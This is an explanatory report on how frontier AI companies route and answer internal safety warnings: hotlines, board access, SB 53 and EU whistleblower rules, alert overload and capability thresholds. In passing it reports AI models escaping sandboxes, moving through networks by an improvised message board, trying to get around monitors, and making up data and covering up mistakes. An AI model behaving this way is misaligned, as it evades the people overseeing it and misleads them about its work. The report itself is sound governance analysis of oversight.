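# How AI organisations respond to internal safety warnings when allocating oversight resources

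## What counts as a warning and as an oversight resource

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to test, monitor and secure those models. Sometimes one of these people, or a tool they run, reports that a risk is present or growing. Someone else usually decides whether to reassign engineers or computing power, or delay a release, in response. Research on these decisions is part of AI governance and draws heavily on older research on accidents, especially in aviation.

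Suppose an employee writes to an executive that a new model is being tested with too little monitoring. The model runs code for hours at a stretch, and nobody reads the logs until the next morning. The executive can either keep the release date or assign two engineers to the problem and set aside computing power for an automated checker, which would probably delay the release. Two OpenAI employees raised much the same worry with top executives, who put the release deadline first, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

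An internal safety warning is a report from inside a company that a risk is present or growing. It can come from a person, a test result or an automated monitor. Oversight is the work of testing, monitoring, securing and, where needed, stopping an AI system. Oversight resources are the staff, computing power, money, schedule time and authority that the company gives to that work. A laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that develops the most capable models. Compute is the processing capacity it uses to train, test and run them.

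### Judgements, measurements and alerts

The most familiar kind of warning is a person's judgement, such as an engineer saying that a test is unsafe, often without a number to support it. Psychologists who study accidents call this "safety voice" and the response to it "safety listening". In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found 172 acts of safety voice in 45 transcripts of cockpit and control-tower conversations before crashes and near misses. Some were flat demands, while others were so indirect that a busy listener could miss them. The first officer of Air New Zealand flight 901, for example, only asked where Mount Erebus was in relation to the aircraft, which later crashed into the mountain. Some were also wrong: an air traffic controller told one Japan Air Lines flight to descend when the instruction was meant for another, and the two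 nearly collided. A warning is therefore a claim about a risk, and a company that obeyed every one would sometimes make things worse.

A measured test result comes with a number and a procedure that someone else can repeat. ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI was running in July 2026, checks whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A jump in the score on such a test is a warning even if nobody on the team feels alarmed. Laboratories' published safety frameworks tie some scores to required safeguards. A test measures only what somebody thought to test, so NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, recommends that organisations write down the risks they cannot or will not measure.

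An automated alert comes quickly, from software that monitors activity as it happens, but people must decide how to respond. Axios reported that on June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks independently) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. A team at the company had watched an agent use the board a month earlier, so the same hazard had produced both a human observation and an automated alert. Warnings in such different forms can easily go to different people.

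### What oversight consumes

Staff, compute, money, schedule time and authority to stop work are separate oversight resources, and most official lists are shorter. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money, compute, and access to information and knowledge to the people responsible for managing large-scale risks. The allocation must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code sets no figure for headcount or compute, so companies have wide discretion over the amounts.

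That list omits time and authority, but the Code covers them elsewhere. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety justification must complete a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market, which takes time out of the schedule. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories may also proceed with development and deployment only once they have found the risks acceptable, so someone must have the authority to stop work when they have not. NIST addresses this authority more directly by asking organisations to assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use.

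The five resources can't simply be added up as "the safety budget", because they don't substitute for one another very well. Money cannot shorten a two-week test in the week before a launch, and a newly hired engineer needs months to learn the system. An automated checker may run on the same chips that the company wants for training and for customers. The usual measure of this demand is monitoring overhead, the extra compute spent on checking a model's activity as a share of the compute being checked. If a training run occupies 1,000 chips and the checker occupies 50 more, the overhead is 5%, and those 50 chips are unavailable for training. Authority requires almost no resources until somebody uses it, which may delay a release.

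Access to information, the remaining item on the EU's list, is more like a precondition for oversight, because a monitoring team without access to the logs cannot monitor, however many staff it has.

### From signal to allocation

A warning has to pass through several steps before resources are allocated, and it can be dropped at any of them. First, there has to be a signal. The signal has to go through a reporting channel, which is a defined route to someone with a duty to consider the warning. Sometimes it is also escalated, which means it is passed up to a person or body with more authority. Someone then has to make a decision, and that decision has to become an allocation, with named engineers, reserved chips or a changed date. Finally, someone has to check whether the risk fell.

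NIST describes a similar sequence, in which organisations map their risks, measure them, and then manage them by "allocating risk resources to mapped and measured risks". To manage risks, an organisation first decides whether development or deployment should proceed at all. It then ranks the documented risks, plans a response to the serious ones, records whatever risk is left over, and keeps monitoring the treatment. NIST has organisations rank risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", so the resources they already have influence the priorities that are supposed to guide how resources are allocated. A company with a very small safety team could follow that guidance fully and still leave a documented risk untreated because nobody was free to treat it.

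The final check is the easiest to skip because spending feels like the answer. OpenAI had put resources into the problem, but the risk remained. In September 2026 the company disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and a retrospective review found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, another printing of the report by Frenkel and her co-authors.

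### Ways of answering a warning

A company can fund the measures requested in a warning. It can delay the test or release while staff investigate, which in effect gives them time as a resource. It can rebut the warning, acknowledge it without committing resources, or ignore it.

Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, sorted similar responses to safety concerns on the flight deck into implementing, declining, questioning, elaborating, dismissing and token listening. Independent coders reached substantial agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect). A useful delay consists of questioning and elaborating, which mean asking for more information and working out what the problem is. If the test keeps running and only the reply is delayed, the delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts.

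Pandolfo and colleagues distinguish good listening from agreement, which earlier researchers mostly treated as the same thing. Their best example is US Airways flight 1549, which struck birds after take-off in 2009. The controller offered a runway, but the captain declined because he could not reach it. He landed in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. An executive who turns down a request for monitoring because the proposed tool would not catch the problem may likewise be right. An executive who agrees that the risk is real but judges it tolerable may also be right, since NIST counts accepting a risk as a legitimate response, alongside mitigating, transferring or avoiding it.

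But having a reason to dismiss a warning isn't enough. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, managers understood the engineers' concern about the booster seals but waived it because they had overlooked it on past launches without consequences. A subtler case is United flight 9963, which Pandolfo and colleagues also examined. In 1968, its take-off warning horn sounded, the captain blamed the trim, and the first officer correctly told him it could not be the trim. The crew continued the take-off while they tried to work out the cause, and the aircraft hit a drainage ditch and caught fire. The first officer had ruled out one explanation, but the crew still didn't know why the alarm had sounded. A rebuttal of a safety warning therefore has to address the hazard, not only the employee's theory of it.

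Acknowledgement without spending is harder to spot, because the initial reply looks like agreement. In 1962 a controller told a South African airliner to descend to 3,500 feet. The crew read the instruction back, did not descend, and collided with another aircraft. Pandolfo and colleagues found that coders needed later turns of the conversation, or the accident, to recognise token listening. Similarly, a company may thank an employee for a warning by email but leave its budget unchanged, and an outsider who sees only the email will mistake it for agreement.

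Silence in response to a warning is also ambiguous. When a small plane kept flying through restricted airspace despite repeated calls, it was impossible to tell from the transcript whether the pilot had not heard, did not care, or could not act. Similarly, an executive who never answers a warning may not have opened it, may have read and discounted it, or may have had no engineers to assign. The first problem calls for a better channel, the second for a different decision-maker, and the third for a bigger budget.

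### How outsiders find out

Almost none of this happens in public. Outsiders learn of it when somebody leaks messages, a former employee talks, a court or investigator obtains records, or the company publishes its own account.

People who leak or speak out take a risk, and that affects which cases come to light. Someone whose warning led to no action might take that risk, but someone whose warning led to two more engineers on the job has no reason to. In 2024 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public-sector ones, and that it is an open question whether they should cover contractors.

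A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. A company receives 100 warnings, acts on 80 and refuses 20. If five of the refusals and one of the warnings it acted on become public, people will conclude that the company refuses five warnings in six, when it actually refuses one in five. Leaked cases are good evidence that companies refuse warnings, but not of how often they do. Warnings that a company acts on tend to become public only when the consequence is too large to hide, as when OpenAI said in late September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns from its own researchers, a decision that DT Next also covers.

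Company reports tend to emphasise the models' behaviour over staff decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the July 2026 break-in at an AI company of that name, opens with how the models circumvented controls and compromised systems. The decision by on-call staff in June appears in the accompanying technical report, where OpenAI also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This admission deserves more weight than a company's praise of its own safeguards. Independent accounts also help. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside research firms published reports on the same day, and that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* relays a further allegation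 from WIRED, but it seems to concern the company's economic research, so it bears on safety reporting only by analogy.

Sometimes the accounts conflict. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Public documents rarely settle such disputes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found no relevant evidence that Anthropic had empowered its trust and safety team, but the team may have been well funded without anyone having written about it.

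Legal investigations may eventually give a fuller picture. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Subpoenaed records can include the warnings that managers acted on. But investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, when one alert out of many has turned out to matter. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts on-call staff had closed that month without any harm.

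Aviation has better records of how people respond to warnings because cockpit voice recorders run whether or not anyone listens to a concern. An earlier study cited by Pandolfo and colleagues examined 172 transcripts of cockpit conversations before accidents. It found only effective listening in 82 and repeated poor listening in 33. So in nearly half of these accidents, the people on the flight deck had responded well to every concern. Leaks alone would not have revealed those 82 cases. The sample includes only accidents, so it cannot show how often crews listen on ordinary flights.

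A warning that nobody voices goes unrecorded. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* explains that employees often keep safety concerns to themselves because leaders may take them as a provocation and because raising them brings no quick gain in output. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25% on whether it has a strong speak-up culture, because OpenAI's framework includes a policy on raising concerns but doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

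AI companies may already keep some record of the warnings that staff voice. OpenAI's framework commits it to documenting the relevant reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* agree to keep track of their key decisions on risk and to give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. These records would include both the warnings that were heeded and those that were refused.

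## How a warning reaches the people who control staff and money

A warning changes a budget only if it reaches somebody who controls one, and that is often not the person who records warnings. An engineer worried about a model can tell a manager, write to an executive, use a hotline, report a breach of the company's safety framework or try to reach the board. The people who receive these reports control different resources. Alerts from monitoring software usually go to whoever is on call.

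### Managers and executives

Most warnings probably start with a line manager. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should usually take safety worries through "normal business channels" such as launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. This works well for small problems, because a manager already knows the project, can reply the same afternoon and can assign two of the team's engineers to the problem for a week. But a manager usually can't take compute from another team or move a launch date, so requests that large have to go to someone more senior. OpenAI expects its managers to escalate concerns "promptly" but doesn't define that in days.

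A warning may inconvenience the manager who receives it. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on xAI's chatbot, Grok. Kim claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leadership a presentation on safety issues. These are one side's allegations in a court filing. If they are true, the warning did not reach the leaders who could have funded a response.

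Employees can bypass the layers of management by writing directly to executives, which can be surprisingly easy. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recalls messaging Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, in February 2026. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. The employee was concerned about Google's work for the US Department of Homeland Security rather than the safety of a model, but a safety warning could take the same route and reach three people who can change almost any budget in the company. But nobody has to answer or log an unsolicited email. Even reaching the right people may not be enough. The OpenAI employees who, as Frenkel and her co-authors reported, took their worries about security to top executives did so, but the release deadline still took priority.

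### Hotlines and reports of broken commitments

Unlike an email, a hotline creates a record of the warning. OpenAI introduced a hotline called the Integrity Line in April 2024, and staff can use it anonymously at any hour. The company's Compliance team runs it, and how a report is handled depends on how the team classifies it.

At OpenAI, a report of misconduct, including breaches of the law or company policy, starts a formal process. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and, barring unusual circumstances, sends the person who made the report an update within 30 days. It may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

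An "AI safety concern", such as weak monitoring or a risky new capability, gets a review instead, which OpenAI stresses isn't a formal investigation. Compliance and internal experts try to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for this.

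Suppose an engineer reports that nobody reads a model's logs overnight. If the executive in charge already knows this and has decided to keep the release date, Compliance can close the case without breaking the policy, even though the engineer thinks the decision is wrong, because the review mainly checks who made the decision and what they knew. OpenAI has a fair reason for this design, since compliance officers would be poor judges of how a model behaves and staff often disagree about risk in good faith. But an employee who wants two engineers and a cluster of chips may get only confirmation that someone with the authority to refuse them did so.

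It can also be unclear which of the two processes applies. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an AI safety concern. But it counts intentional breaches of its safety policies, and any breach of AI safety law, as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did it on purpose, and so can't tell whether the 30-day period has started.

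Anthropic splits its channels differently. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, staff have an emergency alerting system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel doesn't cover a new danger that the framework doesn't mention, because that isn't a breach. The engineer with the unread logs could use it only if Anthropic had promised to read them. Otherwise the warning belongs in the general forum with other staff suggestions.

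Outsiders could read little of the detail until December 2025, when Anthropic published its policy on these reports. AIWI, a group that supports people who speak up about AI, called the publication partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) because it covered only suspected breaches of the framework. According to the version history on the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a March 2026 revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help in the common case where an engineer has noticed something odd but isn't ready to accuse anyone.

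### The board and the on-call engineer

A board can insist on a larger safety budget or replace the chief executive, so it is the most powerful recipient of a warning, but most employees find it hard to reach. In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and grades AI companies, that staff could submit reports to a board member or board committee (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). However, OpenAI's January 2026 policy doesn't list a board member among its suggested recipients. An employee who follows that list depends on Compliance or management to take a safety concern to the board's committee.

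Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, which gives it a way to question what it hears. But the company supplies the content of the briefings, so a warning that managers have already discounted might never reach the Trust.

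Boards also meet too rarely to deal with a test that is already running. Automated alerts are faster but lack a board's strengths. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a critical incident. xAI assigns "risk owners" to watch for such incidents. It may also shut a system down completely while it works out a narrower response, and someone with the authority to do that can act within minutes.

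The on-call staff who handle an alert probably can't hire anyone or reserve chips for next quarter. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026, on-call staff decided that the test could continue. A decision at that level settles the alert without producing a request for more people or compute, so nobody higher up has anything to approve or refuse.

### Which recipients control a budget

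Google DeepMind appears to have given the most detailed promises in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. Its whistleblowing staff acknowledge a report within seven days, provide an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If they miss a deadline, the person who made the report can escalate it both inside the company and to regulators. The whistleblowing staff also seem to have a budget to hire outside AI experts without asking management. They can use it to check whether a warning is correct, which is valuable when managers would rather not know, but it doesn't pay for the engineers who would fix the problem.

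These are the company's own answers, and its public safety framework provides less information to check them against. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, endorsed several changes in the framework's April 2026 version but called the new governance section "thin" and said the framework still relied on internal judgement.

xAI promised much less. In July 2025 it explained that it kept its whistleblowing policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records. In the later survey, the company selected only violations of laws and regulations as explicitly covered. It did not select credible safety concerns that break no specific policy, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did. It also reported no timetable for replying. xAI did say that its investigators could look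 into senior management and bring in outside experts without approval, so a report that gets through might receive a serious investigation.

Meta connects reports to resources most directly. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer both receive every report about a breach of the framework or a catastrophic danger, as does the company's internal governance function. The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director has enough people, money and compute for "state-of-the-art" risk work. An employee's warning about a shortage would therefore go to the executive responsible for fixing it.

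Meta was still developing the reporting protocol when it published the framework. The Chief AI Officer must provide resources for the Director's work, but with no set amount or deadline. The same officer approves the release of new models, which the Director's work may delay.

The table below summarises the routes. The Google DeepMind entries and most of the xAI entries come from the late-2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, so those routes may have changed since.

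| Company | Who receives a report | When a reply is due | What the recipient can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous hotline; Compliance can escalate safety concerns to leadership or a board committee | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days (a target), update within 30 days. Safety concerns: notice when the review ends, with no date | Compliance can call on internal experts; the policy gives it no budget for fixes |
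| Anthropic | An emergency response system, a staff forum or an anonymous channel for framework breaches | No deadline in its public summary | No budget in its public summary |
| Google DeepMind | Apparently board members, compliance, legal, HR, an outside party or a regulator | Apparently 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update and 90 for an outcome | Apparently money for outside experts to investigate |
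| Meta | The governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | "Regular updates" under a protocol still in development | The Chief AI Officer must provide the Director with staff, money and compute |
| xAI | Apparently managers, legal, HR or a regulator; "risk owners" watch for critical incidents | No set times | Money for outside investigators; xAI may also shut a system down |

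### What the law requires

These policies are weaker than they look, because a company can usually rewrite them. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. Most US technology workers are also employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because if nearly everyone tells a manager first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who did so.

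California's *SB 53* (reproduced by FindLaw), which took effect in January 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to provide an internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must then update the employee every month. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) explains that these updates must cover both the investigation and any action taken in response. The company must also give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses.

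The quarterly summary is the most useful part for anyone who wants resources, because it brings warnings to people who can change a budget, even if the managers in between would have preferred to drop them. But the act doesn't specify what directors must do with the summary. A company could comply by telling the employee every month that it was taking no action and giving the board a short account each quarter.

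The protection is also limited in whom and what it covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that, for catastrophic risks, the act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A product engineer who stumbles on a danger may not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although OpenAI's own policy covers them. In *Frontier AI Regulations*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the risks that companies must assess under the act: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that commit serious crimes on their own, and systems that evade human control. A warning that a chatbot is giving distressed users bad advice would probably fall outside that list. Tech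 Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the act for excluding lawful activity by the federal government, which can be dangerous too.

SB 53 can force spending in one indirect way. A large developer breaks the act if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promises a safeguard that nobody has built, an employee who reports this is reporting a legal violation, and the company has to build the safeguard or risk a penalty. The pressure depends on how specific the promise was, since a promise of "appropriate" monitoring is hard to break. It also depends on the size of the penalty, and legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly analysis.

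The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive gives an organisation seven days to acknowledge an internal report and normally no more than three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do. OpenAI notes in the European appendix to its policy that protection extends to contractors, job applicants, former employees and suppliers, among others.

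The Directive also gives companies a reason to respond. If a company takes no appropriate action within the legal time limits, the law may protect an employee who then goes to the press. Most company policies create no comparable risk for a company that ignores a report. However, "appropriate action" need not include extra staff or compute. The protection also applies to breaches of EU law, so it offers less help to an engineer who thinks a lawful test is reckless.

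The United States has no close federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would ban retaliation against people who report AI dangers or violations. It had not become law when OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026. For many employees of AI companies, the most important older protection is a section of California's Labor Code, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. That section protects people who report violations of a law or regulation, but not people who report a serious public danger that breaks no existing law. SB 53 partly fills this gap.

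None of these laws requires a company to make a decision about resources when an employee gives a warning. They protect the employee and, in California and the EU, require the company to reply, which it can do without assigning more people to the problem. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does include a duty to oversee resources, but an employee's report doesn't trigger it.

### How layers of management filter warnings

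Even a well-designed channel won't help if people don't use it. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that employees throughout an organisation may keep the same bad news to themselves because of their managers' fears and beliefs. Some managers fear negative feedback, and some believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers tend to centralise decisions and neglect ways for staff to report bad news. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Senior managers then hear few objections and may take that as agreement.

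This theory is about organisations in general, and Morrison and Milliken didn't test it on AI companies. The evidence from the AI industry is thinner. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it has a stake in the finding, but the finding is plausible because it's hard to trust a process you have never read. Anonymity helps only so much, because a technical warning often reveals who wrote it. If one of the six people who ran a test reports that it was unsafe, the manager can narrow the source to at most those six.

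Layers of management make the problem worse even when everyone means well. Suppose a warning must pass through four managers, and each passes on 70% of the warnings they hear. Only about 24% will reach the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Each manager can defend their choices, since most of the warnings they stopped may have been minor. The warnings that get through may also sound less urgent by the time they reach the top. For example, "We can't tell what this model is doing overnight" could become "the team would like better logging".

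A chief executive with thousands of employees can't read every concern, so some filtering is necessary. But the managers who do the filtering often have their own release dates to meet. SB 53's quarterly summaries and reports made directly to a board committee both reduce the number of people who can stop a warning.

### How volume buries them

Automated warnings pose a different problem because there are too many of them. Unnamed sources told Axios (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*) that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had escaped sandboxes (sealed test environments), hijacked websites, created message boards and tried to get around monitors. The total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

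The number is less alarming than it sounds, but it is still a serious problem for the people who have to review the cases. It includes both successful and failed attempts, some in the real world and others in internal tests. In some of those tests, staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm. Companies also run at least hundreds of thousands of tests, so even rare behaviour produces many incidents.

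Anthropic has reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts. The test was designed to tempt the model, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to ordinary work. Still, the arithmetic shows how a company can collect thousands of alerts without any single dramatic failure.

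If each of 30,000 incidents takes half an hour to review, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year. That would only identify which warnings matter, and the company would still have to fix the problems it found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that its review had not been as fast as the company would have liked and mentioned "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

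The public sees very little of this. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models on September 16, including cases in which models made up data and covered up mistakes. The company also said it would now report and investigate misalignment, where a model acts against human intentions. Companies have good reasons not to publish thousands of unreviewed alerts, but until somebody reviews them, the companies themselves can't say whether the six disclosed cases were the worst.

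A long queue of alerts also changes how staff respond to the next one. If the last 500 alerts of a certain kind were harmless, an on-call engineer will reasonably expect the next to be harmless too. It helps to separate the cases where testers provoked the model from those where nobody did, and to read the unprovoked ones first. The raw count is a poor guide to how much oversight a company needs, because a company that doubles its monitoring will probably find more incidents even if its models behave no worse. Executives who treat a rising count as failure will also give staff a reason to look less hard.

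### Going outside the company

Employees who get nowhere internally can go to a regulator, a journalist or the public, but agreements they have signed may stop them. LawAI warns that AI companies can neutralise whistleblower laws through the agreements they require employees to sign, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how that might work. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements banned former employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. For early employees of a fast-growing company, those shares could be most of their wealth.

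Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the company was changing the documents. This only partly answers the concern, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They said the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and had required workers to waive their right to whistleblower payments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites a Washington Post report.

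The "Right to Warn" letter appeared between those two events. Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated. They asked for an end to agreements that silence criticism about risk and for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and other suitable bodies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and stop punishing people who went public. They didn't ask for a minimum number of safety staff or a share of compute.

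Staff have since got some of what they asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies, and SB 53 requires an anonymous channel. It's difficult to say how much the letter contributed. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew links OpenAI's latest revision to concerns that AI start-ups were ignoring standard rules, and notes that it followed similar steps by Anthropic. By late 2025 OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed to them. Its confidentiality clauses remain, with exceptions for internal reports and disclosures to regulators. An employee who tells a journalist about a flaw in an unreleased model may still be revealing a trade secret.

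Others have resigned and explained why, including Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, in 2024. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, may have had the widest effect on staff elsewhere. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times article, reprinted in the Irish Times, drew on interviews with a dozen employees across the industry and described the reaction inside Anthropic. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now."

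That message fits Morrison and Milliken's account fairly well. Staff had been sharing the worry with one another in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, where they could not change a budget. But six of the employees said that AI workers were also urging senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. In this report's terms, the workers were asking for schedule time, which only executives could grant.

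The executives' answers were sympathetic and conditional. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. A few days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. The timing suggests that staff pressure mattered but doesn't prove it, because the July break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed people throughout the industry, and Amodei may have been planning the essay before Coxon left.

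The drawback of resigning is that the company loses someone who was willing to object. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, raised this when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's posts. She asked those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. It has no formal say over anyone's budget, but a company would find it harder to replace fifty unhappy researchers than one. Signing an open letter carries less risk, but such letters may be losing their influence. Two interviewees said some AI workers joked that they had lost count of how many they had signed.

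## Rules that tie a measured risk to a required response

OpenAI can review and close an employee's safety concern without committing any resources to it. A safety framework is meant to settle the response earlier, before anyone has a release date to meet. The company lists the abilities it considers dangerous, states the level at which each one requires a response (the capability threshold), and promises specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached that level. If the promise is firm enough, a test result can force an executive to reassign engineers from other work.

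People still use judgement at every stage between the score and the safeguard, though, and a company can rewrite its own framework.

### From a test score to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, where a model speeds up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to create a known biological weapon, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a danger without precedent and needs safeguards during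 development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance. A score that reaches this threshold suggests that the model may be risky enough to require a response. The company can then order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or reviews by outside experts, and it doesn't base its conclusion on the scores alone.

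The biology tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, involved a lot of judgement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. Astra refused many of the questions, which can hide its ability, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
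|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

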